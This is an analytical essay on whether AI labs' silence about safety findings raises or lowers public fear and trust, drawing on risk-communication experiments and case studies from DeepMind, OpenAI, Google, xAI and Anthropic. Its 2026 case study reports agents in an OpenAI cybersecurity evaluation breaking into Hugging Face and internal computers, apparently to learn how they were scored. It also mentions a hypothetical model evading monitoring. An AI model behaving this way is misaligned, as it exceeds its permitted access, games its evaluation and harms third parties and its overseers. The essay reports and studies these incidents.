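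Admitting uncertainty sometimes does immediate harm. In an earlier study that Batteux and colleagues cite, very uncertain messages about a vaccine for an imaginary pandemic reduced trust and willingness to take it. Those messages were much vaguer, with lines such as "we are not sure exactly how effective it will be". The University of Copenhagen's *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026) describes more recent research on a 2025 change to vaccine communication by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). According to The Microbiologist's *Changes in CDC communication undermine public trust in vaccines*, people who read messages stressing uncertainty saw vaccines as riskier, were less willing to get them and trusted the CDC less.

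This result doesn't necessarily contradict the British one, because the two kinds of uncertainty are different. The British representative gave a range and explained why it wasn't narrower. A message that mainly raises doubts gives people less information, and readers who know that an agency used to be confident may wonder what changed. If an AI lab said only that nobody can be sure its model is safe, it might both frighten people and lose their trust. It would have a better chance of keeping that trust if it said what it tested, how often the model failed and what the tests couldn't detect, though this could be just as frightening.

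Balanced messages don't seem to reduce readers' trust much. In a British randomized trial from April 2021, summarized by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, researchers rewrote a message promoting COVID-19 vaccines to set out benefits, risks and uncertainties. Readers found the new version no less trustworthy than the original, and those who had been neutral or negative about the vaccine found it slightly more trustworthy. Critics of AI companies who read a frank system card might react the same way.

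### Announcing precautions can cause alarm

The experiments most relevant to perceived risk concern mobile phones. In the early 2000s, many Europeans worried about electromagnetic fields from phones and their transmitters, and officials hoped that precautions would calm them. Wiedemann and Schütz (2005), in *The Precautionary Principle and Risk Perception*, thought people might instead see a precaution as a sign that the danger was real.

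Their first experiment involved 246 students and employees of the University of Innsbruck in Austria. Everyone read that there was a debate about electrosmog and that an international commission considered current exposure limits adequate. One group read nothing more. The other groups also read about one of three precautions:

- The commission recommended keeping exposure from mobile phones as low as possible.
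- Many local communities wanted transmitters kept away from places such as schools and hospitals.
- Switzerland had made its limits ten times stricter in places where people spend a lot of time.

Participants then rated how threatened they felt by electrosmog, from 1 to 7. Those who had read about a precaution felt more threatened on average. The effect was statistically significant for the sensitive places and the Swiss limits, and just short of significant for the general advice. Based on the published test statistic, the precautions account for about 5 percent of the variation in answers, which is fairly small. Before reading the text, the groups hadn't differed in how they rated other risks such as smoking, crime and nuclear power, so it is unlikely that one group simply contained more worriers.

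Half of the participants also read that some scientists saw substantial uncertainty about whether current protection was enough, but this made no difference to how threatened they felt. Surprisingly, the scientists' doubts mattered less than a town's wish to move a transmitter. Wiedemann and Schütz suggest that the sentence about uncertainty may have been too weak. People may also pay more attention to actions taken against a danger than to statements about it.

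In a second experiment, 84 people from the same university read either the basic text or a version that also said many local authorities wanted residents to have a say in where transmitters went. The addition did not significantly affect how threatened people felt, but it lowered their trust that the authorities were protecting public health, even though officials usually offer public participation to gain trust.

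In *The Impacts of Precautionary Measures and the Disclosure of Scientific Uncertainty*, Wiedemann, Thalmann and colleagues (2006) tested the idea again with 639 people at two Swiss universities. News of precautions again raised perceived risk without raising trust. *When precaution creates misunderstandings* then extended the research to nine countries, several kinds of precaution and different ways of describing them. The effect on perceived risk was weaker and varied by country.

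Later experiments suggest that the alarm is mild. Precautionary advice didn't raise people's anxiety, and it didn't give them more symptoms when they sat near what they believed was a working wireless antenna. The rise in perceived risk seems too small to have such effects. If people react to AI as they do to phone masts, a lab that announces a precaution shouldn't expect panic.

These experiments come close to testing the effect of silence that people don't notice. Participants who read only the basic text did not know that anyone had taken precautions, and they were less worried than those who knew. The public is in the same position when a lab pauses work on a model without saying so. This silence lowers perceived risk because outsiders never learn of the pause, which they would have taken as a sign of danger.

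The mobile-phone texts, though, gave little explanation for the precaution. The commission called current limits adequate but also wanted exposure as low as possible, which could reasonably puzzle a reader. A lab that says its models are safe and then announces a pause sends a similar mixed message. Petersen and colleagues' participants, by contrast, read about actual features of a vaccine, and the candor increased their trust. Perhaps authorities gain trust by explaining a danger but not by reacting to one they leave unexplained. This is a guess, because nobody has compared the two directly and the studies differ in topic, country and authority.

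If the guess is right, announcing a pause would raise perceived risk whether or not the lab published the finding behind it, but publishing the finding would earn the lab more trust. Announcing the pause without the finding might then be the worst choice for a lab that wants people to stay calm and trust it, since the announcement would alarm them without explaining the reason for the pause.

### How to test an AI lab's silence

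As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have randomly varied what an AI lab discloses about its safety deliberations and then measured people's beliefs about catastrophe. Such an experiment wouldn't be hard to run. Participants would first estimate how likely an AI catastrophe is and how severe it would be, and say how much they trust AI labs and whether they want governments to regulate the labs. A week or two later, when they had partly forgotten their answers, they would read one of six versions of a news story about a new model and answer the questions again.

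| Version | What the story says about the lab's safety test |
|---|---|
| No mention | Nothing |
| Alarming report | The full results. The model tried to evade monitoring, and some staff opposed its release. |
| Reassuring report | The full results of the same test. The model behaved well, and staff agreed to release it. |
| Noticed silence | The lab ran the test and refused to publish the results. |
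| Vague reassurance | The lab ran the test and says the model is safe, but gives no results. |
| Partial disclosure | The test revealed a problem, which the lab says it has fixed. It gives no details. |

The two full reports are essential because they show how disclosure would have affected people's beliefs. The version that doesn't mention safety work shows what people believe when they don't notice a company's silence.

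Suppose, to invent some results, that people put the chance of a catastrophe at 20 percent after the alarming report, 8 percent after the reassuring one and 13 percent after the refusal to publish. The refusal would have dampened worry by 7 points if the hidden results were alarming and amplified it by 5 if they were reassuring. Its average effect depends on how often hidden results are alarming. If p is that share, disclosure would leave people at an average of

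20p + 8(1 − p) percent.

This equals 13 percent when p is 5/12, or about 42 percent. Silence that people notice would increase worry on average if fewer than 42 percent of hidden results were alarming, and reduce it if more were. Outsiders could use the experiment to estimate how large that share must be for silence to keep people calmer than they should be, but not to find the true share.

The story could also give a reason for the silence, such as security or a wish to avoid criticism, to see whether Myrick's results carry over. Later, half of those who had read about a refusal or a vague reassurance could learn that the results had leaked and were alarming. Comparing them with people who got the alarming report at the start would show whether a leaked secret frightens people more than an ordinary disclosure of the same facts. The researchers would have to tell everyone at the end that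 the story was invented.

Using an invented lab keeps participants' existing opinions of a company from influencing their answers. But those opinions do affect how people react to real news, so it would be worth running the experiment with a real lab as well, if researchers could do so without spreading false claims about it. It would also be useful to survey participants again a month later, because many of these experiments measured answers within minutes of reading, and a difference that disappears by the next day matters much less for public opinion.

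Researchers would need about 390 people per version, or roughly 2,350 for all six, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two versions. Detecting a difference of 0.1 would take about four times as many. Researchers could afford to survey that many members of the public, but policymakers are much harder to recruit. With 100 legislative staff reading each version, the experiment would reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.4, a threshold larger than the effect of a contradicted claim on trust in the British vaccine experiment. Researchers could reduce the number they need by giving policymakers only the versions with noticed silence and the two full reports, and by using answers from the first questionnaire to adjust for how worried each person was at the start.

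## Case studies: the DeepMind acquisition and the OpenAI board dispute

Researchers can control how much participants in a survey experiment know about a secret, but when a real AI lab keeps quiet, people pick up fragments from reporters, rivals and former staff. Years may pass before anyone can compare their guesses with the facts, though this is now partly possible for two older cases. In 2014 Google bought the London lab DeepMind and would not say who sat on the ethics board it had promised to create. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and gave almost no explanation.

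### DeepMind's unnamed ethics board

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported $400 million to $600 million. The Information learned from a leak that Google had also agreed to set up an ethics and safety board for DeepMind's technology. Bosker (2014) confirmed the agreement in the Huffington Post article *An Ethics Board Could Be Humanity's Salvation*, but Google's spokesman would confirm only the purchase. Readers therefore knew about a precaution without knowing what danger it addressed, much like the people who read about restrictions on phone masts in Wiedemann and Schütz's experiment.

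Without an explanation from Google, Bosker turned to a 2011 interview with Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders. Legg had said that human extinction would probably occur eventually, that technology would likely play a part in it, and that AI was the "number 1 risk for this century". Bosker thought the promised board gave his warning extra weight. The frightening part of her article came from what Legg had said publicly three years earlier, but Google's silence mattered because nobody at the company offered a milder reason for the board.

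Lin and Selinger (2014), in *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board*, asked what DeepMind was "so worried about" that it had insisted on a board. At least half jokingly, they repeated the guesses then in circulation, including a robot army and something like Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. They also mentioned, in the same tone, that Google might just want a better search engine. They passed on a rumor that Google was considering withdrawing from a robotics contest run by the Pentagon's research agency, which they took as a sign that it cared about ethics. Their main worry was that the board might be just for show, but on the whole the news of it encouraged them.

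Other early reactions were also positive. Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford group that studied threats to human survival, praised the board. The dangers he mentioned were rapid job losses and mass surveillance. A commentary on a Harvard blog, *Google DeepMind society too must ask more ethical questions* (2014), welcomed the board and argued that society should "take the hint" and think harder about the ethics and law of AI.

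Over the next two years, reporters' interest shifted from the board's purpose to its membership. In *Google on Artificial-Intelligence Panic*, Mizroch (2015) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, another DeepMind founder, wouldn't say how Google chose the members or what powers they had. Suleyman promised to publish the information "in due course", and said he had raised the same objection to the secrecy with Google's co-founder Larry Page. He also called existential risk a distraction and said that people would control AI as they control washing machines and tractors. This was a vague reassurance about the danger many people thought the board existed to prevent. Mizroch points out that Google had recently run a different advisory council, on Europeans' "right to be forgotten" online, with public members and open meetings.

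Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, gave a slightly fuller answer in January 2016. According to a Guardian article reproduced in the blog post *Deep Mind* (2018), he said that DeepMind had convened the board, that it was "progressing very well", and that its purpose so far was mainly to educate its own members. He added that nothing major enough to announce had come up. Outsiders could not check this, which is the problem in Dye's model of disclosure, where a company with no news looks the same as one with bad news. A year later, the Guardian complained that DeepMind still refused to confirm whether the board had officially met. Nature World News called the board "mysterious", although by then Suleyman was suggesting that the risks it had originally envisaged were decades away.

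Far more became public in 2019, when Hodson's *DeepMind and Google* drew on 25 sources, most of them anonymous. One said that the two companies had signed a contract before the sale, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which gave the ethics board control of any artificial general intelligence (AGI) that DeepMind might build. AGI means AI that can do intellectual work as well as people can. Another source said that all three founders sat on the board. If these accounts are right, the board had significant authority, at least on paper.

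Hodson's account contains no sign that DeepMind had already built something dangerous. Some current and former researchers, speaking anonymously because of strict nondisclosure agreements, doubted that its methods could produce AGI at all. That opinion might have reassured a frightened reader, so on this point the agreements may have made people more worried than they needed to be.

DeepMind apparently expected openness to frighten the public more than secrecy would. Hodson writes that the company believed it had to proceed carefully "to avoid scaring the public with the prospect of AGI". He mentions this while describing the many approvals researchers needed to publish, so it may not explain the secrecy about the board. The remark is still useful evidence because labs seldom reveal how they expect the public to react.

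By 2021 reporters had turned to who controlled DeepMind. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, summarized a Wall Street Journal report that Google had ended years of talks about giving the lab a more independent legal structure. Fudzilla (2021) reported that an ethics board made up mainly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work. The companies named two of its members, Suleyman and DeepMind's chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim. This board reviewed new projects and products, so it seems different from the panel in Hodson's contract. In August 2026 Hassabis left the job of chief executive, and no one replaced him. Google described his new role as expanded, but engineers told Fortune (2026) that the lab was losing some of its remaining independence.

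Fear of catastrophe is clearest in coverage from the first weeks, mostly in jokes and the quotation from Legg. From 2015 on, reporters wrote more about whether a company should pick its own overseers in secret, and later about whether Google would let DeepMind govern itself. Distrust of Google lasted much longer than talk of extinction, and much of the remaining coverage expressed curiosity. These articles are a small sample, however, and reporters may dwell on secrecy partly because a refusal to answer is easy to report.

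Publishing the members' names would not have told anyone how dangerous AI was, but releasing the contract might have had a larger effect. In 2014, many people would have been startled to learn that senior barristers had drafted an agreement on who would control a machine as capable as a human. In the phone-mast experiments, people treated precautions as evidence of danger. If they do the same with AI, Google's silence about the contract probably made AI seem less dangerous than it otherwise would have, even while its silence about the members made people distrust the company.

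More openness would not necessarily have won their trust, either. DeepMind's health division had an Independent Review Panel whose members could speak freely. Hodson reports that one member, Mike Bracken, resigned in 2017 over concerns that the panel was window dressing, while its head, Julian Huppert, defended it as more radical than Bracken had expected. The panel oversaw work with hospital patients' data, so their disagreement gave no reason to fear a catastrophe.

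### "Not consistently candid"

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI announced that Altman was leaving because its board had concluded that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The announcement gave no example. OpenAI was by then the best-known AI company, and its nonprofit board could dismiss the chief executive if it thought he was releasing dangerous technology too fast. Rumor research predicts that people talk most when a subject is both important and unclear, as this one was.

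People were connecting the dismissal with safety by the next day. *What Elon Musk has said about Ilya Sutskever* (Mollman, 2023) relayed a Bloomberg report in which anonymous sources said Altman had clashed with Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a board member, over how quickly to commercialize AI and how to protect the public from it. But over the weekend, OpenAI told employees that the decision had nothing to do with malfeasance or with the company's financial, business, safety or security practices, and blamed a "breakdown in communications" (Fortune, 2023).

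The board said little more while most of the company, more than 700 employees, threatened to quit. On Monday Sutskever wrote that he deeply regretted taking part, and late on Tuesday Altman returned. Then Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) gave the public a frightening explanation. Two unnamed people said that before the dismissal, several researchers had written to the board about a powerful discovery that they said could threaten humanity. The discovery involved a project called Q*, which could reportedly solve basic math problems.

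The report was more careful than some of its retellings. The version in The Japan Times (2023) described the letter as one factor in a longer list of the board's grievances. Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, ran Tong, Dastin and Hu's report under the headline *OpenAI staff warned of 'dangerous' AI tool* and added that Altman "was fired next day", though Reuters had said only that the letter came before his dismissal. The headline mentioned the danger but not the board's other grievances, much like the retold stories in Allport and Postman's experiments.

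Late on Thursday, November 23, the investor Marc Andreessen asked on X, "Seriously though — what did Ilya see?" Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and now ran a rival lab, replied that something had scared Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, "enough to want to fire Sam" (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk warns 'something scared' OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever*). Musk had already said the public should know why the board acted, given the power and risk of advanced AI.

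Musk has warned for years that AI could endanger humanity, while Andreessen ridicules people who think so. Andreessen may have been curious, or he may have been making fun of the board. Either way, he helped spread an alarming rumor that probably didn't scare him, so a rumor's popularity is a poor measure of how many people it scares.

### Reasoning from the board's silence

Some people treated the silence as evidence. One participant in an online discussion inferred "from the board's public silence" that explaining its reason would not win back the employees who were leaving, or would do so only with unacceptable consequences. The participant thought this was consistent with a danger that worried OpenAI's safety researchers but not most of their colleagues. Emmett Shear, who briefly ran OpenAI during the dispute, had said that the board did not act over any specific safety issue, but the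 participant took the word "specific" as a hint that safety was involved.

This inference was clever but weak, because boards keep quiet for many reasons, including legal advice and the wish to protect their sources. As with the routine silence of AI labs, the board's silence would be strong evidence of a dangerous discovery only if boards nearly always explained their ordinary disputes in public.

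An OpenAI spokesperson also denied that the researchers' concerns had prompted the board's decision. Helen Toner, a director who had voted to dismiss Altman, resigned later that month and wrote that "we were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work".

In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale. The firm found that trust between the board and Altman had broken down, and that the board's decision to remove him did not arise from concerns about product safety, security or the pace of development. It also found that the board's original statement had been accurate. Fortune (2024) wrote that the summary ended speculation that Altman had done something nefarious. But OpenAI released only the summary, so readers could not check the firm's findings for themselves.

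Toner gave a fuller explanation in May 2024. Hetzner (2024), in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, reports that she disputed the idea that a technical advance had frightened the board. She accused Altman of withholding information for years, misrepresenting what was happening at the company and sometimes lying outright. She said the directors had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter.

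Some people could reasonably find her account alarming, even though it describes no dangerous AI system. If OpenAI's own directors couldn't find out what the company was doing, they couldn't have stopped it from doing something dangerous.

### The rumors compared with the testimony

Sutskever's reasons became much clearer after he testified under oath on October 1, 2025, in Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* reproduces the published excerpts. At the independent directors' request, he had written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He sent it by disappearing email because he feared it would leak. He didn't send it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

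Sutskever repeated the main points at the trial in May 2026. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that he had collected evidence for about a year, and that he and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had long discussed removing Altman. In video testimony quoted by Fortune (2026), Toner said there was "no one single cause" and described a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to board oversight.

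| What people suspected in November 2023 | What later evidence indicates |
|---|---|
| The board had learned of a dangerous discovery | Toner denied that this was the reason, and WilmerHale found no concern about safety. Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. |
| Something Sutskever saw had scared him | He described lying and conflict among executives. He had been waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam". |
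| Altman and Sutskever disagreed about safety and speed | The memo included a complaint about a safety review, but it concerned Altman's honesty. WilmerHale found that the pace of development was not the reason. |
| Altman had done something nefarious | WilmerHale found that his conduct "did not mandate removal". Sutskever's published testimony accuses him of dishonesty and bad management. |
| The board was hiding its real reason behind the word "candid" | Toner, Sutskever and WilmerHale all support the board's original explanation. |

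The complaint about a safety review comes closest to the rumors. In the memo, Sutskever accused Altman of lying to Murati about a colleague's opinion of the Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed models before release. In their questions, the lawyers connected this to GPT-4 Turbo. Sutskever testified that he didn't know whether the model had gone through the review, or whether Altman had wanted it to. If OpenAI had published this part of the memo in 2023, people might have worried that it was cutting corners on safety, but they would have had no reason to think it had discovered a threat to humanity.

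Sutskever's evidence, like the rumors outside the company, relied on secondhand accounts. Most or all of his screenshots came from Murati, and he hadn't spoken to several of the people whose experiences he described. His written claim that Altman had been pushed out of the investment firm Y Combinator for similar behavior was based on what Murati said another executive had told her. He testified that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". When people inside a company can't ask questions openly, they too may have to rely on stories they can't check.

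The excerpts can't rule out the Q* rumor. They skip more than a hundred pages of the transcript, so the absence of a dangerous discovery from the published pages is only weak evidence against it. The timing is stronger evidence, because Sutskever had wanted Altman gone long before the reported breakthrough, though a frightening result could still have hastened the decision. Toner's incentives also count against the rumor. The dismissal had damaged her reputation, and a discovery that threatened humanity would have justified it far better than a series of complaints about honesty. Yet she denied that such a discovery was the cause.

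Q* was a real project. Mollman reports that OpenAI acknowledged it in an internal email after Reuters asked about it, and two people familiar with the work later doubted that it was a breakthrough to fear. The rumor's error was linking the project to Altman's dismissal.

The board's silence probably increased perceived risk among people who believed the rumor of a threat to humanity, because the facts that have come out since are less frightening. This judgment rests only on the rumor's content, since no survey compared people who had heard it with people who had read the memo. The board's one-sentence explanation turned out to be largely true, but many people seem to have ignored it because it sounded too minor to justify such a drastic act. A single concrete example of what Altman had concealed might have made the explanation easier to believe.

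### OpenAI's nondisparagement contracts

In May 2024, while people were still arguing about the board, Vox revealed that OpenAI also restricted what departing employees could say. Hetzner explains that those who broke a promise not to criticize the company could lose their vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned. Jacob Hilton, a former employee, wrote that he had signed such an agreement a little over a year earlier solely to keep his equity, and that it also barred him from disclosing it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former safety researcher, gave up his shares to remain free to speak.

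Altman confirmed that the clause existed. He said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he hadn't known about the clause and should have, and that he was embarrassed.

Contracts like these can make outsiders too calm. Suppose that 20 of every 100 people who leave a lab have a serious safety concern, and that half of those 20 would say so if they were free to. Of the 90 who stay silent, 10 have a concern, or about 11 percent. If a contract persuades all but 2 of the 20 to keep quiet, 18 of the 98 who stay silent have a concern. That is about 18 percent, but an outsider who doesn't know about the contract will still estimate 11 percent.

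After Vox published the story, outsiders had reason to move from the lower figure toward the higher one, even though no former employee had revealed a new danger. They also had reason to distrust OpenAI, and lawmakers later wrote letters and proposed bills to protect whistleblowers. The contracts can't explain all of the earlier silence, since some former employees presumably had no complaint to make. Not everyone kept quiet, either. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team working on how to control highly capable AI, resigned that month and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

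### The silences that drew no coverage

DeepMind's ethics board and Altman's dismissal are well known because reporters noticed that someone was refusing to talk. In these cases, people responded to a lab's silence sometimes by imagining a catastrophe and sometimes with years of distrust and curiosity. The OpenAI board had done something dramatic that needed explaining, while Google had only declined to publish some names. That may be why only the OpenAI board's silence led to a detailed rumor about a discovery. This is hard to confirm from two cases that differ in so many other ways, and neither case shows how often silence frightens people.

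To find that out, researchers would need to compare these cases with silences that drew no coverage. Both companies provide examples. The contract over DeepMind's AGI went unreported for about five years after the sale, and OpenAI used secret nondisparagement agreements for at least a year before Vox wrote about them. Neither silence could have started many rumors during that time, because few people knew that anything was being withheld.

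A fairer study would start with safety decisions that labs did not announce at the time, then examine the coverage. Court records and incident reports published late contain such decisions, with dates. Researchers could list them, check what the press and social media said about each one while it was still secret, and ask survey participants how alarming they find it.

The famous cases could easily mislead anyone who skipped this step. Suppose 5 out of 100 silences make the news, and each leaves the average person's estimate of the chance of catastrophe 2 percentage points higher than disclosure would have. Suppose the other 95 go unnoticed, and each leaves the estimate 0.2 points lower. If the effects simply add up, the 5 famous silences raise the estimate by 10 points in total and the other 95 lower it by 19, for a net drop of 9 points.

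## Case studies: model launches, incidents and pauses

Most of an AI lab's safety decisions never make the news, but a big model launch always does, and reporters can see the same day whether the lab published a safety report with it. Launches therefore let us compare how the press judged labs that disclosed different amounts of safety information.

In an early case of a company speaking openly about risk, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that wrote passable paragraphs, in February 2019 but released only a small version. It feared people would use the full model for spam, fake news and impersonation. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. The Guardian and Wired had run headlines about a text generator that might be too dangerous to release. Anima Anandkumar, a machine-learning researcher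 then at Nvidia, accused OpenAI of hyping its work and spreading fear while keeping other scientists from reproducing it. Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon University titled his blog post about it *OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues*. Critics have continued to accuse AI labs of withholding work for publicity.

### Three launches without a safety report

Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most intelligent model, on March 25, 2025, without a model card. TechCrunch noticed within ten days, and Google replied that it had tested the model and would publish a card when the model became generally available. It published a short card on April 16, but specialists told TechCrunch and Fortune that the card had too little detail to judge the model by. Fuller results, published later, showed that the model had reached an early-warning threshold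 for help with cyberattacks, though not the level that Google treats as critical. Because this result was mildly alarming, the delay probably left the few people who read model cards slightly less worried than they would have been.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on April 14, 2025, without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that it was "not a frontier model" and wouldn't get a system card. A month later the company posted some of the model's safety scores on a new web page. By then outside researchers had run their own tests. After they trained GPT-4.1 further on insecure computer code, it gave hostile or harmful answers more often than its predecessor had. Outsiders could partly make up for OpenAI's silence because anyone could buy access to the model.

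xAI had the longest delay, publishing Grok 4's model card on August 20, 2025, six weeks after it released the model on July 9. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist then working at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible". People at rival labs are well placed to notice what is missing from a launch, but they also have something to gain by pointing it out.

The people who noticed these gaps were mostly AI researchers, former lab employees and a few technology reporters. General news outlets seem to have paid little attention. The Gemini delay reached a somewhat wider audience in August 2025, when British legislators wrote to Google about it. The day before Grok 4 launched, an existing version of the chatbot praised Hitler in public posts on X. News organizations around the world covered the posts, but it was mainly TechCrunch and Fortune that covered Grok 4's missing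 safety report.

Journalists covering the three omissions wrote that companies were breaking promises and cutting corners. None of the omissions seems to have led them to write about catastrophe. Their coverage gives readers a reason to trust a lab less, but it doesn't show how dangerous the lab's model is.

### Mythos: a danger announced in advance

Anthropic took nearly the opposite approach in April 2026. It announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that only selected companies and maintainers of widely used programs would get access, to let them repair their systems first. Although the public couldn't use the model, Anthropic published a system card for it of more than 200 pages.

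Anthropic withheld the details of most of the flaws because nobody had fixed them yet. For some, it published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document without revealing its contents. Once the document is public, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the document existed when the hash was published. The hashes did not let readers judge the flaws in April, but they prevented Anthropic from inventing or improving those findings later. Britain's AI Security Institute also tested the model, so people did not have to rely entirely on the company's word.

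General newspapers covered Mythos Preview immediately and focused on the danger rather than on missing paperwork. Some critics again suspected a sales pitch. Candor alone does not explain the alarm, because Mythos Preview was much better at hacking than the models of 2025, and a lab is more likely to announce a danger when it has found a serious one. Still, readers could hardly have become alarmed about a restricted model without being told about it.

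### OpenAI's break-in and its two pauses

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI called this a "warning shot".

Outsiders learned the details gradually. In August the independent evaluator METR reported that about 700 agents had taken part in the attack, and that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. By November OpenAI had also acknowledged that a few agents had reached its own research computers. In the meantime, pollsters had asked the public about the incident. California also sued over it.

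On August 18, OpenAI announced its first pause, which covered some training, and said how long it would last and why. Axios's headline presented the news as a standoff between labs in which OpenAI had backed down first. A reader who follows the AI race may likewise see a pause as a competitive move instead of a sign of danger. The people who felt more threatened after reading about precautions against phone masts had no rival phone companies to compare, so they were unlikely to interpret the precautions that way.

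The second pause, from September 20 to October 1, covered the training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models. Condon's headline linked it to agents that had probed US government websites. In a fuller account published in November, OpenAI said that a research model had gained limited internet access. These may well be the same problem, described first by what the agents did and later by OpenAI's failure to contain them, but readers in September had only the first, more dramatic description.

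By then commentators had been arguing about AI danger for weeks. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, argued that recent reports about AI's destructive power were reason to "be afraid, and regulate aggressively". Four days later Sharp (2026), in *Some of All Fears*, accepted that anxiety about AI is rational but called the previous ten days of conversation "absurd and irresponsible". He had already criticized a retelling of the agents' hack that he considered science fiction. The novelist and critic Cory Doctorow (2026), in *LLMs are real, AI is fake*, rejected the whole idea of AI going rogue.

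All three writers were reacting to public statements by labs, evaluators and departing employees. Fear was widespread in September 2026 even though OpenAI alone disclosed six more incidents that month, which suggests that silence was not the main cause. But much of the information was late and incomplete, and nobody knows how people would have reacted to a prompt, full report in July.

### The encryption rumors of November 2026

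The next scare came in November 2026, when a secret that turned out to be almost harmless led to two weeks of growing rumors that AI had broken widely used encryption, according to *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026). Most of the rumors were about RSA, a method that protects much of online banking and commerce.

Anthropic had announced nothing, but people connected with the work had hinted at it. The Information's *Why Anthropic’s Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts* mentions vague social media posts from employees and researchers' claims that they had seen the findings. On Sunday, November 29, Anthropic engineer Steve Weis shared a link to the website of the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of 21 experts. The group had not yet published the statement promised on the page.

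That weekend, Elon Musk said he had heard the rumor about RSA-2048, a standard version of the method, "from a few people". On Monday morning, Germany's information security agency announced that it was reviewing the claim. The headline of *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* (Tangermann, 2026) presented the review as a warning that RSA "may have been cracked". An official check on a rumor was treated as evidence for it, much as the roadblocks were in Washington State in 1954.

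Anthropic published four papers that evening. One described how a quantum computer might attack two new encryption standards, which governments want people to adopt because they should withstand such computers. The other three supported the security of the mathematics behind those standards. The review group, which had seen the results in advance, estimated that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations. For comparison, the observable universe contains roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms. No existing quantum computer could attempt the attack.

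Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Just Released the Results That Had the Cybersecurity World Sweating Bullets*, called the papers "a total nothing burger". The silence almost certainly made people more worried than prompt publication would have, because the hidden result was much milder than they imagined. The silence lasted only days after most people had noticed it, and the papers ended the RSA rumor in its original form, but only for about two days.

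### Did Anthropic profit from saying nothing?

The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argues in a New York Times essay, quoted at length by Parekh (2026) in *AI*, that as a rumor spread online, Anthropic "said nothing, which greatly fanned the flames of freakout". According to Parekh, people online were telling each other to fill water jugs and print out their documents. That same Monday morning, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for more regulation of the most advanced AI, and the company's shares rose by more than 15 percent over the day. Tufekci admits that she can't prove the labs engineer such panics, but she objects that they benefit either way, and that Anthropic let its shares climb when a single post could have stopped the rumor.

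One post denying the rumor might not have ended it. Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had seen a result he called "very significant", had already written that it didn't concern RSA. Reuters reported on Monday that the announcement would be about post-quantum encryption, but the rumor continued. A denial from Anthropic would have carried more weight and taken very little effort.

Anthropic had another reason to choose its words carefully, which outsiders learned only on December 5. Its researchers had also found weaknesses in cryptography that people use today, and it was consulting the US government on what to say about them. It almost certainly knew about the weaknesses by November 30. It could truthfully have said that the coming papers weren't about RSA, but reporters would then have asked whether it had found anything wrong with current encryption, and it could not truthfully have said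 no.

The share price doesn't fit Tufekci's argument neatly either. If a false rumor had pushed the shares up, they should have fallen when the rumor collapsed, but Tangermann writes that they were holding strong on Tuesday morning. Perhaps the real papers impressed investors, or they had been buying for some other reason.

The broader accusation that labs talk about danger to sell products or to get rivals regulated comes in several versions, some of which conflict. bianet's *Bu yazın yapay zekâ abartısına aldanmayın* (2026), a Turkish commentary, argues that describing models as "out of control" markets them as superhuman and helps companies avoid answering for their own actions. Doctorow, by contrast, thinks people inside the companies have frightened themselves, which would make their warnings sincere but mistaken.

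Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, defends the warnings. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, in which over half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe and permanent. He adds that Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, and says Amodei constantly insisted while at OpenAI that the company's work was too dangerous to release. Amodei was one of the GPT-2 researchers, so this also bears on the oldest version of the charge.

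Alexander makes a good case that the fear is sincere, but Tufekci's complaint about that weekend doesn't depend on insincerity. Someone can believe that AI might kill everyone and still notice that a rumor is good for business, and a lab can profit from a silence it kept for some other reason. Her charge would be much stronger with evidence that Anthropic had considered denying the rumor and decided not to. That evidence could come from internal messages but not from share prices.

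### Official warnings and the joint statement

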